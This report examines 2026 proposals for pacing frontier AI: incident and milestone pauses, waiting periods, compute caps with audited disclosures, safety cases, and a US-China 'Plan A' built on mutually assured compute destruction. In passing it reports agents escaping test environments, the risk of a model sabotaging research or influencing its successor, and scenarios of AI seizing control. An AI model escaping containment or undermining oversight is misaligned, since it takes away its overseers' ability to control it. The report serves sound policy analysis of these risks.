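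A written pact to slow down would be much easier to challenge in court, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could reply that they were setting safety standards, which competitors in many industries do legally. That defence would work better for an agreement to test models in a certain way than for one to improve them more slowly.

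Asking for a law is safer because American courts generally protect companies that petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. This is another practical reason to address a letter like "Pacing the Frontier" to the government, whether or not the signatories considered it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. When Anthropic disclosed its own pause, it listed "lawful" among its conditions for a pacing mechanism. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. OpenAI later promised in a policy statement to build voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support".

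They may both be right, because they may be discussing different kinds of cooperation. Companies can already share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour with little legal risk. They would face far more legal risk if they agreed on how much computing power to use for research or when to release their next models, and those agreements would affect lead time most.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies divide up a market or keep prices high in the name of safety. Guidance avoids that, but it doesn't bind private customers, who can still sue for three times their losses. Only Congress can remove the risk of these lawsuits. Until it does, company lawyers have a strong argument against signing any agreement that sets the pace of AI development.

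### Pauses triggered by incidents and by milestones

Both of OpenAI's pauses began when something went wrong. Nobody can rush to finish research before such a pause, because nobody knows the date in advance. An incident also gives managers a concrete reason to stop, which is easier to act on than a forecast.

An incident is weak evidence of how close takeoff is. A company could automate most of its research without a model escaping, or have one escape while its models were still poor researchers. A pause prompted by an incident also tends to last only until the problem is fixed. OpenAI resumed once it had fixed and tested its network controls, which was the right condition for that problem but was unrelated to the pace of AI research.

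Pausing after incidents also puts companies that look for them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused in September because its monitors caught the model within minutes, whereas a company with worse monitoring might have noticed nothing and kept training. OpenAI doesn't pause after every escape. According to EconoTimes, California sued it in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents got out of test environments. Many of these may have been part of the same few events, but the company still decided for itself which ones justified a pause.

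A milestone pause starts when a model reaches a chosen level of ability, before anything has gone wrong. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes an industry-wide version, in which a developer stops certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop related work too. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though it is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough.

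The August pause was partly of this kind, because a capability threshold triggered the restrictions on Astra. Advances in automated research have had a weaker effect. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, a level that requires tighter security but no halt. Reaching that level therefore stopped less research than a brief connection to a public chatbot did.

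Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictable pacing would help outsiders plan, but, like any announced threshold, it would also give developers an incentive to rush or to hide a model's abilities.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own milestone rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. Such a rule could add far more lead time than the pauses of 2026, because companies would have to wait until the safeguards were ready. It would also need steps that outsiders could measure, and Anthropic has struggled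 to define even its own threshold in such terms. Competitors would have to reach an agreement of the kind that the subscribers have already challenged in court.

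## Waiting periods, a delayed training run and compute caps: how much time each would add

On 30 November, the day Altman and Brockman proposed their limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a plan that included numbers. His second essay on pacing lists five requirements he wants in a law for frontier companies: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that holds models back until their safeguards are good enough. He still thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Because he gave the speed limit in days, forecasters could estimate within two days how much time it would add.

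### What Anthropic proposed and what it promised

The speed limit is a *waiting period*. A company that finished a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei sees no harm in using models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have done for years, but he thinks it would be dangerous to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. He wanted a workable line between these extremes, and a waiting period lets models help with research while keeping the newest one out of it for a while.

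Anthropic is adopting a much shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to the promise reproduced in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei calls the promise an experiment and says the wait may grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the short period as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to balance safety against investors' wish for new models. The company had gone public earlier that month.

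Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve the new model's alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

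### Why a two-month wait costs less than two months

A company keeps working while it waits, using its previous model. Suppose takeoff is four model generations away, and each generation would take 6 months of work at today's pace. Each finished model speeds up work on the next, so the company works at 1, 1.5, 2 and then 3 times today's pace and reaches takeoff in 15 months.

Now suppose the company must wait two months before it uses each new model for research. In the first two months of the second generation, it still works at speed 1 and completes 2 units. The other 4 units take about 2.67 months at speed 1.5.

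| Generation | Speed with the newest model | Months without waits | Months with two-month waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 1.5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Total | | 15 | 16.83 |

Three two-month waits add 1.8 months in total, not 6. For each wait that ends before the next model is finished:

**delay = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)**

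Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculated how much time Anthropic's promise would add if no progress happened during the waits. He assumed six more model generations before AI was out of control, each with a 14-day wait, for a total of 84 days. He meant that assumption to be generous, but still found the promise lame. By the formula above, six waits would add 84 days only if every new model were infinitely faster than the last.

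If companies instead improve their models in many small steps, the delays add up to roughly the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total speed-up in research from AI, provided that the wait is short compared with the time over which research accelerates. The total delay is about one waiting period if research becomes 2.7 times as fast, and about two if it becomes 7.4 times as fast. The number of models a company builds along the way hardly affects this total.

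The AI Futures Project saw a political advantage in a waiting period. People who doubt that AI will speed up research very much can accept one, because they would expect to lose little by it.

### How the AI Futures Model turns a policy into a delay

The published estimates for these measures nearly all come from one forecasting tool. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The calculation goes round in a loop:

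1. Human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments combine to produce research effort.
2. Research effort makes software more efficient, but each gain is harder to find than the last.
3. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute determines how capable the best model is.
4. A more capable model does more of the research, which raises the effort in the first step.

A waiting period weakens the fourth step because an older model does the research. A cap on computing power reduces experiments, automated researchers and training at once. A delayed training run slows the growth of training compute for six weeks but does not affect research.

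Forecasters estimate how much time a measure would add by running their model with and without it and comparing the dates on which AI reaches a chosen endpoint. Several inputs are educated guesses, such as AI researchers' estimates of how much extra computing power for experiments would help, so the forecasters repeat the comparison with many plausible values and report the median delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used two endpoints. The first is when AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is when it can automate nearly all white-collar work. Two of Lifland's colleagues made the estimate for a compute cap, using a vaguer endpoint.

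| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
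| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The 14-day wait delays the first endpoint by 14 days and the second by 28. The logarithm rule gives these delays if AI makes research about 2.7 times as fast by the first endpoint and 7.4 times as fast by the second. The match is only rough because new chips, which a waiting period doesn't affect, also speed up research.

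Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to the training run would put off the arrival of dangerous AI by only two or three days, at most 7% of the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime, then use them in the postponed run. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the gaps between competing companies, and a customer choosing between models would notice six weeks.

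Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. A likely reason is that the multiplication in the third step applies each new discovery to all the training a company has ever done, even though the company has to train a model with the new method before it benefits.

Neither figure includes the effect of reassigning staff, which may slow Anthropic more than any of its other steps. Parekh reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. If they were doing work that AI can't yet do, their absence could slow research more than postponing a run does.

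### How much confidence the estimates deserve

Lifland says the waiting-period figures have "high uncertainty" and come from wide distributions. They also assume that the longer wait would begin in January 2027, when the new Congress takes office, and that it would apply to every incremental improvement in a model. He calls both assumptions generous. If a law took a year to pass, AI might fully automate research before the first wait began.

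Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a later endpoint, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The longer wait is more than four times the shorter one but adds only 3.4 times the delay, probably because a long wait also slows the arrival of new models, so the company has less to gain from the model it is holding back. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

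Their results fit well with Lifland's, but they used the same model, so a mistake in its design would affect both. METR's findings have already undermined an important assumption in the model's 2025 version. That version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous forecast, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

That error affects the predicted dates more than the delays, because each delay is the difference between two runs that share the error. If a stronger feedback loop changed the delays at all, it would lengthen them.

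*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model without the loop and gets a completely different answer. It assumes that better algorithms come from computing power for experiments, with no separate contribution from AI researchers. If growth in computing power halves, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A waiting period would have no effect in this model, because it would only keep a better AI researcher out of the laboratory. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about AI researchers is contestable and rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

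### Later takeoff or longer warning

All the estimates in the table are delays to an endpoint. As with the six-month pause proposed in 2023, only the part of a delay that comes after the warning lengthens the lead time. In the toy example, suppose the warning comes when the company finishes the second generation and takeoff begins when it finishes the fourth:

| Toy case | Month of the warning | Month of takeoff | Lead time in months |
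|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Two-month waits | 10.67 | 16.83 | 6.17 |
| Half pace from the start | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Half pace after the warning | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The waits delay takeoff by 1.8 months but lengthen the lead time by only 1.2, because the first wait also delays the warning. Halving the pace from the start delays takeoff by 15 months, but 10 of those months come before the warning.

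The same split applies to Lifland's figures. If the warning is the doubling that METR found in autumn 2026, it has already happened, and the full delays add to the lead time. If the warning is the full automation of AI research, only the difference between the delays to the two endpoints adds to it, which is roughly 1.5 to 3 months for the longer wait and two weeks for Anthropic's. These differences are approximate because they come from subtracting one median from another.

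The year added by a compute cap would also count in full for anyone who took METR's finding as the warning. If the warning were a later milestone, such as the full automation of coding, part of that year would come before it. The AI Futures Project pointed out in August that slowing down before this milestone mostly delays the milestone and adds less time to the takeoff that follows.

### A cap on computing power for research

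A compute cap is by far the largest of these measures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities research. Their definition of capabilities research includes experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with any of these, as well as work that helps both safety and capabilities.

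In their example, a company spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, 20% goes to capabilities, 51% to customers, and most of the rest to safety research and classifiers that watch for misuse. The company keeps all its chips and could sell far more of their output, which makes a cap easier to accept than a shutdown. Leicht (2026) reports in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Mark Zuckerberg had already suggested Meta might shift computing power this way.

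Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A simple calculation supports the order of magnitude. A company that cut the share of its computing power used for capabilities from 66% to 15% would have less than a quarter as much for that work. If software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, a formula that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the company would work at about half its earlier pace. Twelve months of remaining research would then take about two years. The pace would fall further once AI did most of the labour, because the AI systems doing the research would also need chips.

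They call the estimate rough and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They also think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project has estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. A cap is milder than a stop, so it would probably leave some of the American lead intact, but not enough for another such year.

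A cap also gives companies a stronger reason to rush than a waiting period does. If a cap will halve the pace of research from January, each extra month's worth of research a company completes in December saves it two months later. A company that finished a model just before a waiting-period law took effect would avoid at most one wait, and only if the law had a legacy exemption. In the toy example, the first wait delays a company by two-thirds of a month.

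### Caps or waiting periods

Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), compared the two policies a week before Amodei's essay. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, they judged caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period does little until the next model is much better than the last. They would ideally combine the two, but if one turned out to be much easier to pass, they would push for it. They were replying to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who preferred to restrict the use of new models inside companies.

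Much of the disagreement is about what drives progress. If AI assistance caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, as METR estimated, taking the best AI away from researchers should slow them considerably. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to add computing power for research as its researchers became more productive, because ideas are worthless until someone tests them. When he allows for this, AI's share falls below 50%, and he concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict computing power.

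His formula also implies that a waiting period can delay a company by much less than the length of the wait. A model that doubles research labour makes software progress about 46% faster, since 2^0.55 is 1.46. A two-month wait for that model therefore delays the company's software progress by 19 days.

Waiting periods have advantages besides the time they add. Compared with the AI Futures Project's own plan for limits on computing power, a nine-month wait allows faster progress while AI is weak and slower progress when it is strong. The group thinks time is more valuable at the later stage, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more to help with safety. A waiting period also prevents the newest model from sabotaging any research it is barred from working on.

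A long wait might even help outsiders see takeoff coming. Companies might release a model to customers before their own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happens now. The public could then test the model's abilities before it sped up any research, instead of learning about a milestone months late. Anthropic's current approach won't have this effect, because it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

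### Whether auditors could check

Unless outsiders could see how companies use their chips, only the companies themselves could check whether they were complying with a cap. Larsen and Dean therefore want *verified compute disclosures* before any cap. A company would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different types of chip into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

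The fuller website version of the proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), adds safeguards against misreporting. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. Companies would first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

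Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong reasons to evade it. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, or 40% more than it should. By Tadepalli's formula, it would then do software research about 16% faster than it would at 15%, which would weaken the policy but not ruin it.

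Leicht is less hopeful about limits on inputs. He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also "fairly easy to game". The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research, because much of the work makes a model both safer and more capable.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid some of those judgements. Companies would have to use, say, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that slipped capabilities research into the safety share would fund that work alone but share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the results less useful.

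A waiting period is simpler to check in one respect, because an auditor needs to know when the company built a particular model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send the auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the fingerprint, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially be ten days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

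The harder part is still judging what a company uses a model for. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work makes this more difficult because the auditor has to tell safety research from capabilities research, as under a cap. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but it would drop such exemptions if companies abused them. Dean and Larsen point out that the logs for a compute cap record which model did which work, so they could also help verify a waiting period.

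### Limits on inputs or proof of safety

The last of Amodei's five principles would stop a company from training or using a model above a certain capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. Other proposals put this in terms of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model won't cause serious harm. If auditors aren't convinced, work stops until the company answers their objections.

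The AI Futures Project liked risk assessment in principle. Its August proposals called a well-run system the best of its options, because a company would slow down only when doing so made people safer. A company that caught a model trying to influence its successor could withdraw that model, whereas a fixed compute cap would let the company continue with the model more slowly.

In its own example, the group assumes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI seizing control and that good safety cases could reduce this to around 40%. With three companies at the frontier, each could then add a risk of about 1% a month. Assessors would have to distinguish a company with a 1% monthly risk from one with a 5% risk, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

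By late November the group was arguing for limiting inputs first. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Even a perfect test of whether a model was safe to use would miss other dangers, such as a foreign government stealing the methods behind it. He would start with a blunt rule, such as a six-month wait before a model can do AI research or a tight limit on computing power, and develop better ways to assess risk in the meantime.

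Safety cases still have an advantage in timing, because a permanent 15% cap delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a company cannot win an exemption by making its models safer. Westover concedes that risk assessment should help decide the pace of research, but objects to relying on it alone to slow research while the science is so immature. Leicht would eventually combine limits on inputs, safety requirements and a direct limit on the speed of progress.

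### Two charges of regulatory capture

Westover fears that safety cases would lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Nobody can yet show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Companies might then carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

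Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a different accusation, calling Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. People who make this complaint usually mean that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt.

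The plan also keeps some burdens that a company seeking protection would want to remove. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a company should remain liable for the harm it causes even if it has followed the new law. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. But the plan includes tighter export controls on China, which would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors, and it would require every company to have the kind of outside evaluators that Anthropic already has.

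A fixed cap leaves officials less room for favouritism than a safety case does, because every company faces the same percentage. But it would preserve the advantage of whichever company owned the most chips, since fifteen per cent of a very large stock can still support a lot of research.

### What counts as a significantly better model

Both of Amodei's versions of a waiting period are vague about which models would trigger it. The proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's promise covers models that advance "the frontier", which could mean the best model Anthropic has built or the best that anyone has. On the second reading, Anthropic would not have to observe the waiting period for a model that only caught up with a competitor's.

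The wording matters because Lifland's estimates assume that every improvement triggers a wait. In the toy example, the first model makes research 50% faster, the second makes it about 33% faster than the first did, and the third makes it 50% faster than the second did. If only improvements of at least 50% counted as significant, the company could use the second model immediately, and the total delay would fall from 1.8 months to 1.3.

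Companies would have a clear reason to prefer a narrow definition. They could defend one in good faith because capabilities are hard to measure, as Anthropic's trouble with its own threshold for automated research suggests. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model triggers the 14-day wait. It would gain very little by cheating, since it would lose so few days of research to the wait, but a 90-day wait would give it much more reason to argue over the wording.

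annawang's proposal compares each version with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up. If a significant improvement means 20%, the second 10% step triggers a wait, because two such steps make the model 21% better. Comparing each version with the previous model would be especially weak, because a company that improved its models by 10% at a time would never trigger a wait, however much they improved in total.

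Under the same proposal, a developer that wrongly said its model was exempt would pay a penalty, even if it found the mistake itself. That would push companies to be cautious in doubtful cases, but it could also discourage them from looking for mistakes. annawang does not say how large the penalty would be.

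## Plan A and the risk of a faster takeoff after a pause

The waiting periods and compute caps that forecasters assessed in late 2026 would delay takeoff by about a year at most. In July, the AI Futures Project had published a far more ambitious plan, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Data centres would keep growing during the delay, so if the agreement failed, developers would restart the race with much more computing power than they had when they stopped. Takeoff could then be far faster than it would have been without a pause.

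### What the two governments would agree to

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a year-by-year story in which the plan succeeds. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group thought superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

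Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to see where the other's chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors can trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips to sites that the other side can audit.

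AI companies would have to publish their research, and an international consortium would decide which new algorithms were too dangerous to use. From about 2030, the consortium would limit software advances and let models improve mainly through more computing power. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop making AI more capable once it roughly matched the best human experts, and would use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

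In a July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so the story's 2029 deal already looked late. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had already come to favour passing domestic rules first and then inviting China to match them.

### Why the plan relies on more chips

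A company can make AI more capable by scaling up a familiar design or inventing a better one. The AI Futures Project thinks scaling up is safer. Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people or other models can check for signs of trouble. A more efficient design might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call *neuralese*. With enough chips, a company could reach the same ability with a familiar design and keep the reasoning readable.

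Chips are also easier to control than ideas. A secret project could use a leaked algorithm immediately, but it would still need a data centre to run it. Even Forethought, which published the main objection to this part of the plan, agrees that growth through hardware is probably safer while the deal holds.

### The dry tinder objection

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to a city that stops an approaching fire outside its gates, then builds huge wooden structures to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have without them. The wood represents the compute overhang, which would keep growing while software progress was paused.

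The AI Futures Project expects the world's AI computing power to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, for a total of roughly a hundredfold. After another year or so at that rate, growth slows to somewhere between 25% and 100% a year, which gives roughly another hundredfold by 2040. The group also estimates that each tenfold rise in computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. So:

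**speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold rises in computing power)**

A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises, so a takeoff in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. Four tenfold rises by 2040 would make it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, which Forethought rounds to 600. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

Kokotajlo accepts the basic point. He told his interviewer that if the agreement broke down, developers might have one or even two orders of magnitude more computing power, and "the whole thing will just go by even faster". Under the fivefold rule, takeoff would then be 5 to 25 times as fast, which matches Forethought's calculation for a breakdown by 2033.

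Algorithms would also accumulate, so a country that broke the deal could immediately start using every published technique that the consortium had banned. More companies and countries would be able to start a takeoff, because the plan deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If any of them could reach superintelligence within days, each would have a reason to go first out of fear of the others.

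How much a faster takeoff matters depends on how dangerous takeoff would have been without a deal. Forethought points out that if the chance of extinction was already 99%, a takeoff 100 times as fast could hardly make it worse. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented a software-driven takeoff, the plan could cause a fast takeoff by removing that shortage.

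### How solid is the fivefold figure?

The fivefold estimate is plausible for a single tenfold rise in computing power because it lies between the speedups for fixed labour and for fully automated labour. On Cotra's assumption about labour and experiments, ten times the computing power for experiments makes software research about 3.2 times as fast when the amount of labour is fixed. If AI does all the labour, the extra chips also add researchers, and research could go ten times as fast.

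Small changes in that figure make a very large difference after four tenfold rises. With 3.2 in place of 5, the one-year takeoff lasts five weeks in 2033 and almost four days in 2040. With 10, it lasts under four days in 2033 and 53 minutes in 2040. Nobody could plausibly do a year's worth of experiments that each depend on the last in 53 minutes, however many chips they had, so a rule of this kind must fail at some point.

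Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Standard models of automated research leave out this limit, because they assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

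AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. A million AI researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating one another's work.

Suppose the one-year takeoff includes a month of waiting that extra chips can't shorten, for example ten rounds of experiments with three days of unavoidable waiting in each. Only the other 335 days speed up:

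**length of takeoff = fixed waiting + (365 days − fixed waiting) ÷ speed-up**

| Waiting that chips can't shorten | Takeoff in 2033 (25 times) | Takeoff in 2040 (625 times) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 30 days | 43 days | 31 days |
| 90 days | 101 days | 90 days |

Even a 30-day floor of fixed waiting makes takeoff in 2040 last a month instead of 14 hours, and the second hundredfold rise in computing power shortens it by only 12 or 13 days. But the objection still holds, since takeoff is about twelve times as fast as it would have been in 2030. The 90-day floor reduces that to about four times.

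The floor could also fall during the pause. Trammell notes that faster chips shorten each chain of calculations and that better tools let more researchers work at once. Forethought argued in 2025 that better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies might keep shortening them. A country that broke the deal could also use years of published results to skip some of the experiments.

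Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up the work. Trammell thinks the standard forecasts hold if they improve at this as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows. Slower improvement could mean a slower takeoff, or a higher but steady rate of progress. Nobody has good data on this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

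### Destroying the data centres after a breach

The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the overhang if the deal fails. Kokotajlo wants the world to return to roughly where it was before the agreement, which means getting rid of the data centres that countries built afterwards. The group calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

Under Plan A, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to find their own ways to sabotage each other, whereas Plan A would have both countries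 deliberately make their data centres and chips easy for the other to disable.

The response to a breach has to be faster than the takeoff. Suppose it takes two days to detect a breach, three to decide what to do and one to destroy the data centres. With no fixed waiting time for experiments, those six days would take up about 40% of a takeoff in 2033, and a takeoff in 2040 would end more than five days before the attack. With 30 days of fixed waiting, six days would be only a fifth of the 2040 takeoff. Whether the threat works could therefore depend on how long the experiments take.

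Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breach so quickly and reliably. A government planning one could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse that work. The government could also keep copying its best models and algorithms to a safe place before the data centres were hit. In Alexander's account, the sites' network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Those precautions are mainly meant to stop an AI from escaping, and a government with its own staff on site may get around them.

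The country under attack might also send troops to defend its data centres, or might have secretly disabled the part of the chip that responds to the messages. Forethought proposes forbidding the United States from having any military presence near the country that hosts its data centres, with matching rules for other countries. A third power makes this harder. If Europe's data centres were split between sites near China and sites near the United States, neither country could destroy them all alone, and the United States would need China's help to stop a European breach.

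Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. A country that punished a breach would lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other could therefore stop that country from punishing the breach.

China would have a particular reason to hold back. In the story's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Both also store some chips out of reach of attack, in their pre-deal proportions of 80% and 8%. Mutual destruction would leave China with a tenth as much computing power as the United States, down from more than half as much. This relative gain for the United States could make its own threat more believable, but might also tempt it to exaggerate a minor Chinese breach.

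A country that destroyed its data centres could soon rebuild them if it kept its chip factories and the robots that build factories, so those would have to be destroyed too. By then they would make up most of the physical economy. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the story only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a dividend from AI-driven growth supports the public. A president who ordered the destruction would cut off most voters' income to stop a danger they might not believe in.

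As a possible fix, Forethought raises the idea of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy before anyone could intervene.

The arrangement might never get that far. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if they were put there so that the United States could easily attack them.

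### Freezing chips and advancing software slowly

Forethought leans towards the reverse, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories while AI improved through carefully limited software research. If that deal failed, developers would have about as much computing power as when it began, so extra computing power would not make takeoff faster. The ban would also be fairly easy to verify, because few factories make advanced chips.

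The drawback is that software research leads sooner to designs whose reasoning people can't read, when the AI available to help study them would be less capable. Forethought replies that someone will eventually have to learn to make such designs safe.

Leaks are also a bigger problem under a hardware freeze. Under Plan A, the hidden 1.5% of chips is too little for a quick takeoff. By the fivefold rule, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would take about 19 years to do what the full stock could do in one, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade. Stolen software would shorten that time, and a hardware freeze would leave more new software worth stealing.

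Forethought would limit the damage by favouring algorithms that work well only with a lot of computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was worth about as much as having 6 times the computing power in a training run of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times at 10^17 operations. A secret project with few chips would therefore gain much less from stealing an algorithm of this kind. The same property makes Plan A's overhang worse, because a banned algorithm could become more valuable as the data centres grew.

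Forethought's strongest argument is that freezing chips is easier to undo than building data centres. Governments that froze chips could build more data centres later if they found the software too dangerous, though it would take time. But if they built the data centres first and then found that they couldn't detect cheating, they would have to destroy very expensive machines and would face enormous pressure to keep them.

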